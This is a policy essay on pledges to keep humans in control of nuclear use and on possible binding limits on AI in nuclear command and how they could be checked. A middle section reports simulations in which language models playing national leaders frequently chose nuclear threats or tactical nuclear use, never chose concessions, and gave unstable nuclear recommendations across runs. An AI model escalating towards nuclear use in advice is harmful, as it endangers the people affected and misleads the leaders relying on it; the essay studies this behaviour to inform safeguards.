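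Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without one, the two countries could use the same phrase to justify very different degrees of machine autonomy.

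## The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use

Jiang's worry that a shared phrase can hide different meanings already applies to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects human-control pledges from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) but has none from Israel or North Korea. The pledges' wording varies considerably, and no international pledge is legally binding. As of July, the main nuclear powers were not discussing with each other how to put the principle into practice.

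### The NPT paper of 2022

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain made a similar pledge in its June 2022 defence AI strategy, promising to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The pledge does not rule out using AI in those systems.

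Two months later, Britain, France and the United States presented a more detailed promise at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this 1968 treaty, most countries renounce nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members normally meet every five years to review how the treaty is working, and they adopt a final document only by consensus.

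In their working paper *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were not announcing a change. The paper does not mention AI. The pledge is one of nine items on risk reduction. In another, the governments promised to maintain procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and think in a crisis, and in a third they offered to work on secure links between the capitals of the nuclear powers.

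The authors hoped the conference would endorse some of these items, but it ended without a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that this was because Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The pledge therefore remained a promise by three allies.

### Seoul and Lima, 2024

In September 2024 South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of meetings open to governments, companies and researchers. The final text, the "Blueprint for Action", repeats the key wording of the 2022 paper almost exactly and describes human control as "especially crucial". About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Pakistan was among them, but China was not. The organisers had excluded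 Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. That summer, the White House had disclosed that China was refusing to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans.

China changed its position within ten weeks. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that they must keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

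Xi may have accepted the Lima text after his diplomats declined the Seoul one because its wording is narrower. The Seoul text covers everything critical to "informing and executing" a decision, while the Lima text covers only the decision. Beijing may also have preferred to make the commitment directly to an American president than to join a long list of countries at a summit hosted by a US ally.

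### American law and policy

The United States has written the principle into national policy several times. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This pledge closely matches the NPT paper, and officials probably worked on the two texts at about the same time.

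In October 2024 the White House made this policy a rule for its own agencies. Its framework on AI in national security, described in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), prohibits agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. Agencies could seek a waiver for other risky uses, for example if the safeguards would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but not for the nuclear rule. The rule is only a presidential policy, so a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

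Soon afterwards, Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". Because this is a law, it is harder to reverse than a White House framework. But the quoted principle covers only the execution of the decision, not the information that reaches the president, and "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

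The Trump administration rejects most international rules on AI, but it kept the broader version of the pledge, which was one of its predecessor's main promises about AI. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

### Statements from Moscow, Beijing and New Delhi

In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on military AI, Russia accepted the principle of human control but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. It called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. In its 2026 NPT report, Russia went further on nuclear weapons, claiming to ensure that "human involvement and judgment play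 a decisive role", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders.

Since Lima, China has set out its formal position in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. According to the paper, humans must bear ultimate responsibility, and "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. It's unclear whether warning software counts as a relevant weapons system.

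Xi's statement at the White House on 24 September 2026 was much more general. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi calls for preventing the misuse of AI, says that "AI must be kept under human control", and then calls for AI to serve human progress. The passage does not mention nuclear weapons, so the sentence about human control is best read as a view about AI as a whole. It does not replace or add to the Lima statement, and neither government has withdrawn what its president affirmed in 2024.

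India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle.

### What each wording leaves open

The table compares the main wordings, read literally, with the five steps of nuclear command: sensors, assessment, the leader's decision, the order and execution.

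| Statement | Operative words | Steps covered | Steps left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022; Seoul summit, 2024 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | All five, where an action is critical | Any action that a government considers non-critical |
| US Congress, fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" | Order and execution | Sensors and assessment |
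| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leader's decision | Sensors, assessment, order and execution |
| India, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Leader's decision, and perhaps earlier ones such as raising the alert level | Sensors, most of assessment, and execution |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | None by name | Depends on what "decisive" means |
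| Xi, September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | None by name | All five |

Under the Lima wording, a president would keep control of "the decision" by choosing from a list of possible responses. Separate programs could still conclude that an attack was under way, rank the responses on that list, and compose and send the order.

The Lima text also doesn't specify when a person must decide. Suppose a leader switches on an automatic retaliation system at the start of a crisis, and it fires three days later after losing contact with the capital. The leader could claim that switching it on was the decision. The 2022 wording makes this defence much harder, because people must also control the carrying out of the decision.

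The 2022 wording lets each government decide which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean no more than an officer watching a screen. The American phrase "in the loop" does not help much. The Pentagon defined it in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise their targets, and that definition does not easily fit an analyst reading a warning display.

The pledge is hard to apply to software that discards false missile tracks. If the software wrongly discarded a real missile, the president would decide without knowing about it, so the filtering is surely critical to informing him. But no officer could review every discarded track in the few minutes available. Read strictly, the pledge would rule out such software, and governments clearly do not read it that way. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the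 Arms Control Association's director, quotes the head of US nuclear forces, who in March 2026 called AI and machine learning "now integral" to his command's mission, where they help to interpret vast streams of data. Kimball worries that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision.

The most important thing the Lima text omits is the time a leader needs to question the software's output. The three Western governments addressed this in 2022 in a separate item on giving leaders time to think.

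### The General Assembly vote

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Like nearly all Assembly resolutions, it isn't binding.

The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. This demand is broader than any of the nuclear powers' own pledges because it covers the whole network. The Assembly also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously, to explain how they carry out those policies, and to report on them voluntarily as far as national security allows. It put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

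No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, sets out the votes and several of the explanations:

| Country | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| United States, Britain and France | Against | The text ignores the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command |
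| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how states run their systems and disclose information |
| India | Abstained | Not given in the commentary |
| Israel and North Korea | Against | Not given in the commentary |

The Western complaint is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as better verification. A government that expects AI to give its president clearer warning could reasonably object to this. But the omission is a weak reason to vote against a principle that all three governments had already endorsed. The request to publish policies and explain how they work was probably a larger obstacle, since it would have led them to describe systems they keep secret.

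*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one the year before. The US delegation objected that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The objection was to the companion resolution, but it probably also influenced the nuclear vote.

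RSIS sees the resolution as a platform for further talks. It keeps the subject on the agenda, but it also shows a wide gap between the countries that made the pledge, which want to interpret it themselves, and countries without nuclear weapons, which want to supervise it.

### Two setbacks in 2026

The third REAIM summit, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records as postponed, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Earlier meetings in the series had spread the 2022 wording to about 60 countries. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the summit's declaration. China again did not endorse it, and neither did the United States, although it had supported the Seoul text.

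The NPT review conference opened in New York on 27 April. Its first draft called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many countries supported this, and several wanted to add a specific duty for the nuclear powers to keep humans in control of decisions to use the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* compares two later drafts and shows that the drafters dropped this language. The second revision still called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. The third, issued a day before the conference ended, referred only generally to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. Apparently to compensate, the drafters moved the sentence that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought"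 to the first operative paragraph. The five recognised nuclear powers had jointly endorsed that sentence in January 2022, but it does not commit anyone to running their forces in a particular way.

According to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. It was thus resisting in a joint document roughly what it had promised in its own national report. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because Russia can interpret its own sentence about "decisive" human judgement as it likes, while other members could quote an agreed text against it at every later meeting.

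The conference then failed for another reason. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus, chiefly because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme and Iran refused to accept it. Even if Russia had dropped its objection to the AI language, that language would have been lost with the rest of the document, because under the consensus rule a dispute over one subject can block the entire text. Flatoff and Kimball report that the next review conference will be in 2031.

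### What the nuclear agreements contributed

The NPT helped the pledge spread to other forums. The three governments wrote the 2022 paper for an NPT conference and presented it as a way of carrying out the five powers' statement of that January. Officials then reused the paper's wording at the Seoul summit on military AI, and the General Assembly quoted part of it in resolution 80/23. The treaty's review meetings also gave governments a regular occasion to restate their positions. The United States and Russia restated their policies in reports for the 2026 conference, and France used its own report to recall the 2022 commitment.

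There is much less evidence that the NPT caused the policy. Britain had announced its promise before the 2022 conference, and the three governments called theirs long-standing. India and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, made similar statements elsewhere. Governments that worry about AI, or want to look responsible about it, can evidently make these statements without the treaty. The NPT gave them an audience and a convenient text, much as the Cold War agreements did for the countries that copied them.

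The Lima statement, by contrast, did not come out of a nuclear negotiation, because China had suspended its nuclear arms-control talks with the United States that July over arms sales to Taiwan. In the White House readout, the nuclear sentence is in the paragraph on AI, which opens by crediting the two countries' talks on AI and their support for each other's UN resolutions on the subject. This suggests that the nuclear pledge resulted from the talks on AI.

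That would be spillover in the opposite direction from the one advocates of nuclear diplomacy usually have in mind, and the case for it is only moderate. The governments had held a single round of AI talks, in Geneva that May, and diplomats often describe new language as building on earlier work. Relations had also improved since the leaders' meeting in California in November 2023, after which senior military contacts resumed. That improvement, and Biden's wish to secure what he had gained with Xi before leaving office, could explain both the AI talks and the pledge.

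The label still mattered because China had stopped nuclear arms-control talks, partly to punish the United States, but could discuss one aspect of nuclear weapons as an AI issue without appearing to give in. Separating the two subjects may be useful again, although the officials who know most about nuclear forces may then not take part.

### Did anyone give anything up?

Critics can argue that governments have pledged not to do something none of them wanted to do. Leaders have strong reasons to keep the power to start a nuclear war for themselves, and the Western governments admitted that their pledge changed nothing. The United States has since expanded the use of AI in its nuclear command, and the pledge has not obviously stopped any project.

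This is mostly right, but automatic retaliation does have supporters, such as the American writers who want an equivalent of the Soviet Perimeter system. A promise to keep humans in control makes such a system politically harder to build, even if no government is planning one now. China's long refusal also suggests that Beijing saw some disadvantage in agreeing to the sentence, though it may have disliked the precedent of a joint nuclear commitment more than the content.

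After two years, Sullivan's reply that the Lima statement was a first step holds up fairly well within the United States. The principle survived a change of president, entered the law and became a rule for government agencies that allows no waiver. Together, these are a more practical obstacle to an American official who proposed automating a launch order than a line in a summit readout.

The step has led to very little between countries. Xi's September 2026 statement is broader than the Lima text but less precise. No two nuclear powers have agreed on what "control" requires of an officer or a president.

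ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian commentary, attributes the limits of the UN effort to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Vague wording is another cause, and governments could do more about it than about the others. Russia refuses to sign undefined terms, and Jiang, from the Chinese side, has asked for a definition. Both objections would be easier to meet if the text named particular actions, such as approving a launch order, and the person who must take each one. A pledge would need at least that much detail for another country to check it.

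## What a binding limit on AI in nuclear forces would say and how it could be checked

A binding agreement has to specify what officers and software contractors may not do, which the human-control pledges don't. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, Arms Control Today, 2026) and *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026) both call for more specific safeguards. The table compares four possible clauses.

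| Clause | Closest public proposal | What armed forces would lose |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic launch | Kimball's binding commitment to human control; Jiang's rule that AI must never decide alone on nuclear use | Guaranteed retaliation after an attack that kills the leaders |
| No AI system as the sole source of an attack warning | None from a government; it would extend American practice | Some speed, and confirmed warnings when only one kind of sensor still works |
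| No AI recommendations on nuclear use | None from a government | Strike options that update within minutes; forecasts of an enemy's reaction |
| No AI interference with another state's NC3 | Sisson's and Jiang's rules against attacks that software starts on its own | Some cyberattacks on an enemy's command network |

### What each clause would forbid

The clause on automatic launch is the easiest to write. It could prohibit any system that can send or carry out an order to use nuclear weapons without a new order from a person holding a named office. The word "new" would prevent a state from claiming that switching the system on was the decision to use the weapons, a claim the Lima text allows. The clause need not mention AI, since a simple system of sensors and a timer could also launch a missile.

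Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally, and ideally bindingly, to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The military disadvantage would fall mainly on a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. Such a government could still authorise officers in advance to retaliate, much as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, so the disadvantage would be smaller than it might seem.

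A warning clause could require confirmation from two sources that share neither sensors nor software before anyone tells a leader that an attack is probable. American practice already calls for two kinds of sensor, but if a single program interprets the data from both, one software error could produce a false confirmation. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones.

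Armed forces could keep these tools under the clause if each stream of data had its own software. They would have to give up programs that merge satellite and radar data before people have looked at each separately, although the Pentagon hopes such merging will reveal connections that analysts miss. The clause would also cause problems if a war had already destroyed one set of sensors, because the surviving set could never produce a confirmed warning.

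A ban on AI recommendations would be the hardest to draft because it's not always clear what counts as a recommendation. Advising a president to fire would clearly count and calculating a missile's flight time would not, but a program that shows him only three of forty options also influences his choice. Kimball worries that such shortlists may leave out solutions a person would have thought of. A narrow clause could prohibit software from ranking nuclear options during a crisis but let planners use it in peacetime.

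The clause on interference addresses threats to nuclear command systems. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi describe this danger as growing because non-nuclear weapons can threaten these systems, many of which also serve conventional forces. Sisson and Jiang would prohibit only attacks that AI starts without human authority. A broader clause prohibiting any AI-enabled attack on nuclear command would have much greater drawbacks. In a conventional war, an attacker trying to cut ordinary military communications might breach the clause by accident, and a defender could shield ordinary traffic by routing it through the protected network.

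A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would be simpler but probably a mistake. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) lists cybersecurity for NC3 among the areas where the Pentagon is making progress with nuclear AI. A complete ban would therefore remove a defence against the interference that the fourth clause would prohibit. Scharre and Depp also report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. If they are right, the United States would give up less by accepting limits now than in a few years.

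### Why independent warnings are worth protecting

An example with invented figures shows what the warning clause would protect. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in a million, and a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000.

An alarm from such a reliable sensor sounds like near-certain proof of an attack. In fact it means a chance of about 9%, because attacks are even rarer than false alarms. Over a billion days, the numbers are as follows:

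- Attacks occur on 1,000 days, and the sensor detects 999 of them.
- No attack occurs on the other 999,999,000 days, but the sensor raises a false alarm on about 10,000 of them.
- Real attacks therefore account for 999 of about 10,999 alarms, or 9.1%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for a single day:

(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.091

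A second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, would confirm 998 of the 999 detected attacks. It would repeat only 0.1 of the 10,000 false alarms on average, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. When both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 998 ÷ 998.1, or about 99.99%.

If one AI system processes both feeds and makes the same mistakes with each, the second alarm adds no information. The same 10,000 false alarms simply appear twice, and the chance of an attack stays at 9%. Partly shared errors fall in between:

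| How often the second feed repeats a false alarm | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 100,000 (independent errors) | 99.99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% |
| Every time (errors coincide) | 9% |

The duty officer sees two alarms in every row and can't tell from the screen which row applies. The clause would therefore need to keep the two sources independent, whether or not they use AI. Two AI systems could satisfy it if separate teams built them and trained them on different data, but a single program without AI that handled both feeds would violate it. During the American false alarm of November 1979, officers could check their screens directly against the radars and satellites, which showed no attack.

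Requiring two alarms would double the share of attacks that go unconfirmed, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, because either sensor could miss an attack. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike might object even to this small increase, though it could still act on a single alarm as long as it treated that alarm as unconfirmed.

The example also depends heavily on the starting figure. In a severe crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm would then raise it to 99%. Their estimate would come from intelligence about the other side's intentions, and AI increasingly helps to prepare that intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, argues in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that the most consequential risks may come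 from AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true", and not from AI with authority over the weapons. A mistaken intelligence summary could do as much damage as a faulty sensor, and a clause on warning systems would not cover it.

### AI advice in simulated nuclear crises

The case for restricting AI recommendations depends partly on how good those recommendations are. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and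 only that model was told it was an accident.

Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule pushed already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

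Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. This is worrying for a decision that may have to be made in minutes, though Payne notes that the deadlines were part of different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other differences between the scenarios.

These percentages are weaker evidence about real advice than they appear. Each model's figures come from only 14 appearances. The count of tactical use includes every action above that level, some of which were threats, so it may overstate how often the models used the weapons. Payne also gave the models instructions that a staff officer's software would not have, telling them that one leader was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, in a game that somebody would win.

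*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test and collected many more answers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers cast real countries as the decision-maker, varied some of the wording and asked eight models each question five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

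The models chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of escalation responses. They chose nuclear threats much more often, and the two options together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers. This combined share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited those policies.

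The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek, the least consistent model, did so for 42%. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points, but significantly affected only two of the other seven models.

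A multiple-choice test can't reproduce a crisis. When models were allowed to answer "none of the above", they chose it in 19% of a small sample of escalation responses, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The questions were also all in English, which may have affected the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the language of the prompt can strengthen restraint and, according to Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

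Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did compare models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis and found the models more aggressive. Human experts also disagree with each other, so some variation between answers is not a serious flaw in itself.

For drafting a clause, the variation in a model's answers from run to run matters more than their average aggression. A government could instruct a model to be cautious, but a president who consults it once sees only one of several answers it might have given, and would not know that the next run might have given the opposite answer on using nuclear weapons. This supports a ban on single recommendations more clearly than a ban on software that sets out the arguments for several options.

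### How much people trust automated advice

A person who can reject a recommendation offers little protection if he rarely does. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or they had a favourable view of AI.

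Military training may help people avoid relying too much on algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did a target-identification task. After giving a first answer, they received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task, and they judged better when to trust the algorithm.

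This is encouraging but limited evidence for nuclear command. The cadets were volunteers taking a short survey, with no lives at stake and no incoming missile. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference. They also warn against the opposite error of rejecting good advice. In their account, the combat system on the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

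Reliable software can make the problem worse. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people wrongly trusted automation more often when its accuracy was always high than when it varied. The invented sensor above would raise a false alarm about once in 274 years, so most officers would never see one in their careers, and few would learn from experience what a false alarm looks like. Regular exercises with deliberate software errors would probably strengthen human control more than a rule requiring an officer to approve each warning.

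### The detargeting promises of 1994 and 1998

Governments have already made promises about the software settings of nuclear weapons. A long-range missile's guidance computer stores data on its target. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that, by the end of May, they would stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. The United States removed the target data from its newer missiles. The older Minuteman III needed a target at all times, so crews aimed it at points in the ocean. The United States and China made a similar promise in June 1998.

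The promises were meant to improve safety, since a missile launched by accident would fall in the sea. But neither agreement provided for inspection, and satellites could not reveal the contents of a guidance computer. Clinton still told American audiences for years that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. Crews could also restore the wartime targets within minutes, perhaps seconds. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a leading critic of high alert levels, argued that a Russian missile fired by accident would return to its wartime target automatically, in which case the Russian promise did not make Americans safer from an accident.

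The promises also did little to prevent later threats. In June 2007 Putin said that Russia would have to find new targets in Europe if the United States built missile defences there. The threat was credible because retargeting a missile takes almost no effort or time.

A promise to keep an automatic launch program switched off would have the same two weaknesses. Outsiders could not check it, and the owner could reverse it in the crisis it was meant for. A stronger limit would depend on something slower to change than a setting. For example, if crews had to turn keys by hand to complete a launch circuit, a government that wanted automatic launch would have to rewire its silos and submarines, which would take months and involve many people, some of whom might reveal the change. Rival governments would still want a way to check that turning the keys was the only way to launch.

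### Why inspectors may learn too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why inspection often fails to solve this problem. An agreement has to let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. When the same visit reveals both kinds of information, there may be no level of inspection both sides can accept.

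Their formal model includes a condition for an agreement without inspectors, which relies on each side's own intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, a state will comply if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the benefit of avoiding an arms race or war through the agreement, which the state risks losing if the other side detects its cheating. G is what the state would gain from successful cheating compared with being caught. λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful attempt, and k is the cost of trying. δ discounts future gains and losses. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected gain minus the cost.

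Software makes this condition hard to meet. Changing a program costs little and outsiders are unlikely to notice, so k and τ are both close to zero. If they were exactly zero, the condition would reduce to S ≥ G, meaning the agreement holds only if its benefits are at least as large as the whole gain from cheating. Even this may be optimistic, because Coe and Vaynman assume that the other side learns at once when cheating has succeeded, which is more realistic for a new missile than for a hidden program.

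Their historical cases show how governments handled the trade-off. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors though it had little left to hide. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In the interwar years, governments could limit battleships because spies could count them in the shipyards. Britain resisted inspection of other forces partly because it would have exposed how few weapons Britain had.

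The INF negotiations offer a more hopeful precedent. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that it could not accept them at its own most secret factories. The final system was narrower and included a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

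Such a sensor is difficult to design for nuclear command. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a launch console has a hand-operated key, but to rule out a circuit that bypasses it, he would need to trace every route by which an order can reach a weapon. He would then know how to block those orders in a war, and the inspected country could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost never emerged where military versions looked like civilian ones and the technology was in wide use. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI in general to fall into it. Inspectors would have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, and the same code might reveal other military or commercial secrets.

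Limits on AI in launch systems may be somewhat easier to verify than limits on AI as a whole. Civilian nuclear plants look much like plants for weapons material, but Vaynman and Volpe found that governments accepted intrusive inspections of them because the technology has few other uses and inspectors would learn little about the rest of the armed forces. Launch consoles have only one use, but limits are harder to verify in warning and communications networks that also serve conventional forces.

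Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That delay is tolerable for a rule against probing another country's command network, where a first intrusion may do limited harm. Such a limit is useless against an automatic launch, because the first observable violation would be a nuclear attack.

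The four clauses therefore present different problems for an agreement without inspectors:

| Clause | What another state could observe | Temptation to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic launch | Published doctrine, crews and exercises, but not a hidden bypass | High for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike |
| Two independent warnings | Very little | Low, because each state wants to avoid acting on a false alarm |
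| No AI recommendations | Almost nothing | Moderate, especially in a crisis |
| No AI interference with NC3 | Some intrusions, but often not who ordered them | High in a war |

The clause on independent warnings looks the most promising. Nobody could verify compliance, but a state that broke it would mainly endanger itself, so G is small. The clause may add little, because it only commits states to act in their own interest. It could still help if it made governments look for shared software they had not noticed, or helped cautious officers argue against buying a contractor's faster product.

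### Why governments wait

Governments might avoid some of these problems by agreeing on limits before they have built anything they want to hide. Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that secrecy makes such early agreements unusual. A country with an early lead keeps its work secret so that rivals can't copy it, but secrecy also prevents each side from seeing how far the other has got. The leader thinks its advantage is safe and sees no reason to give it up. By the time it discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is close to use or in service, and both sides would have to give up more to accept limits.

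Canfil argues that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted governments with reason to expect their lead to be short. He draws on data on early agreements since 1850 and on cases that include weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. Governments restricted both in the 1970s, through a ban on hostile changes to the environment and a treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed, so they do not always wait.

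This explanation fits AI in nuclear forces fairly well, since neither Washington nor Beijing can observe the other's nuclear software. Perry World House adds that governments also wait because they want to keep their options open while they are still learning what a technology can do. It argues that rapid AI progress is less of an obstacle than people think. Armed forces absorb new tools slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to nuclear systems that will still be changing for years. The opportunity for an agreement may therefore last longer than the pace of new model releases suggests, though governments can't know when it will end.

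### Declarations, reviews, tests and definitions

Declarations would be the simplest partial check. Each government could list the steps of nuclear command where it uses machine learning and the steps that always require a person, without handing over any code. The lists would be hard to verify, and a dishonest government could leave things out, but others could compare them with budgets, contracts, exercises and leaks. A false written statement is also riskier for an official than silence, because a later disclosure would expose it.

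Fail-safe reviews need no foreign inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes them in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold reviews that cover AI.

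AI undermines some of the assumptions behind older reviews. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reviewers could once assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. The Initiative also notes that the builders of frontier AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A useful review team would need both kinds of specialist and the authority to examine intelligence and targeting software outside the nuclear command.

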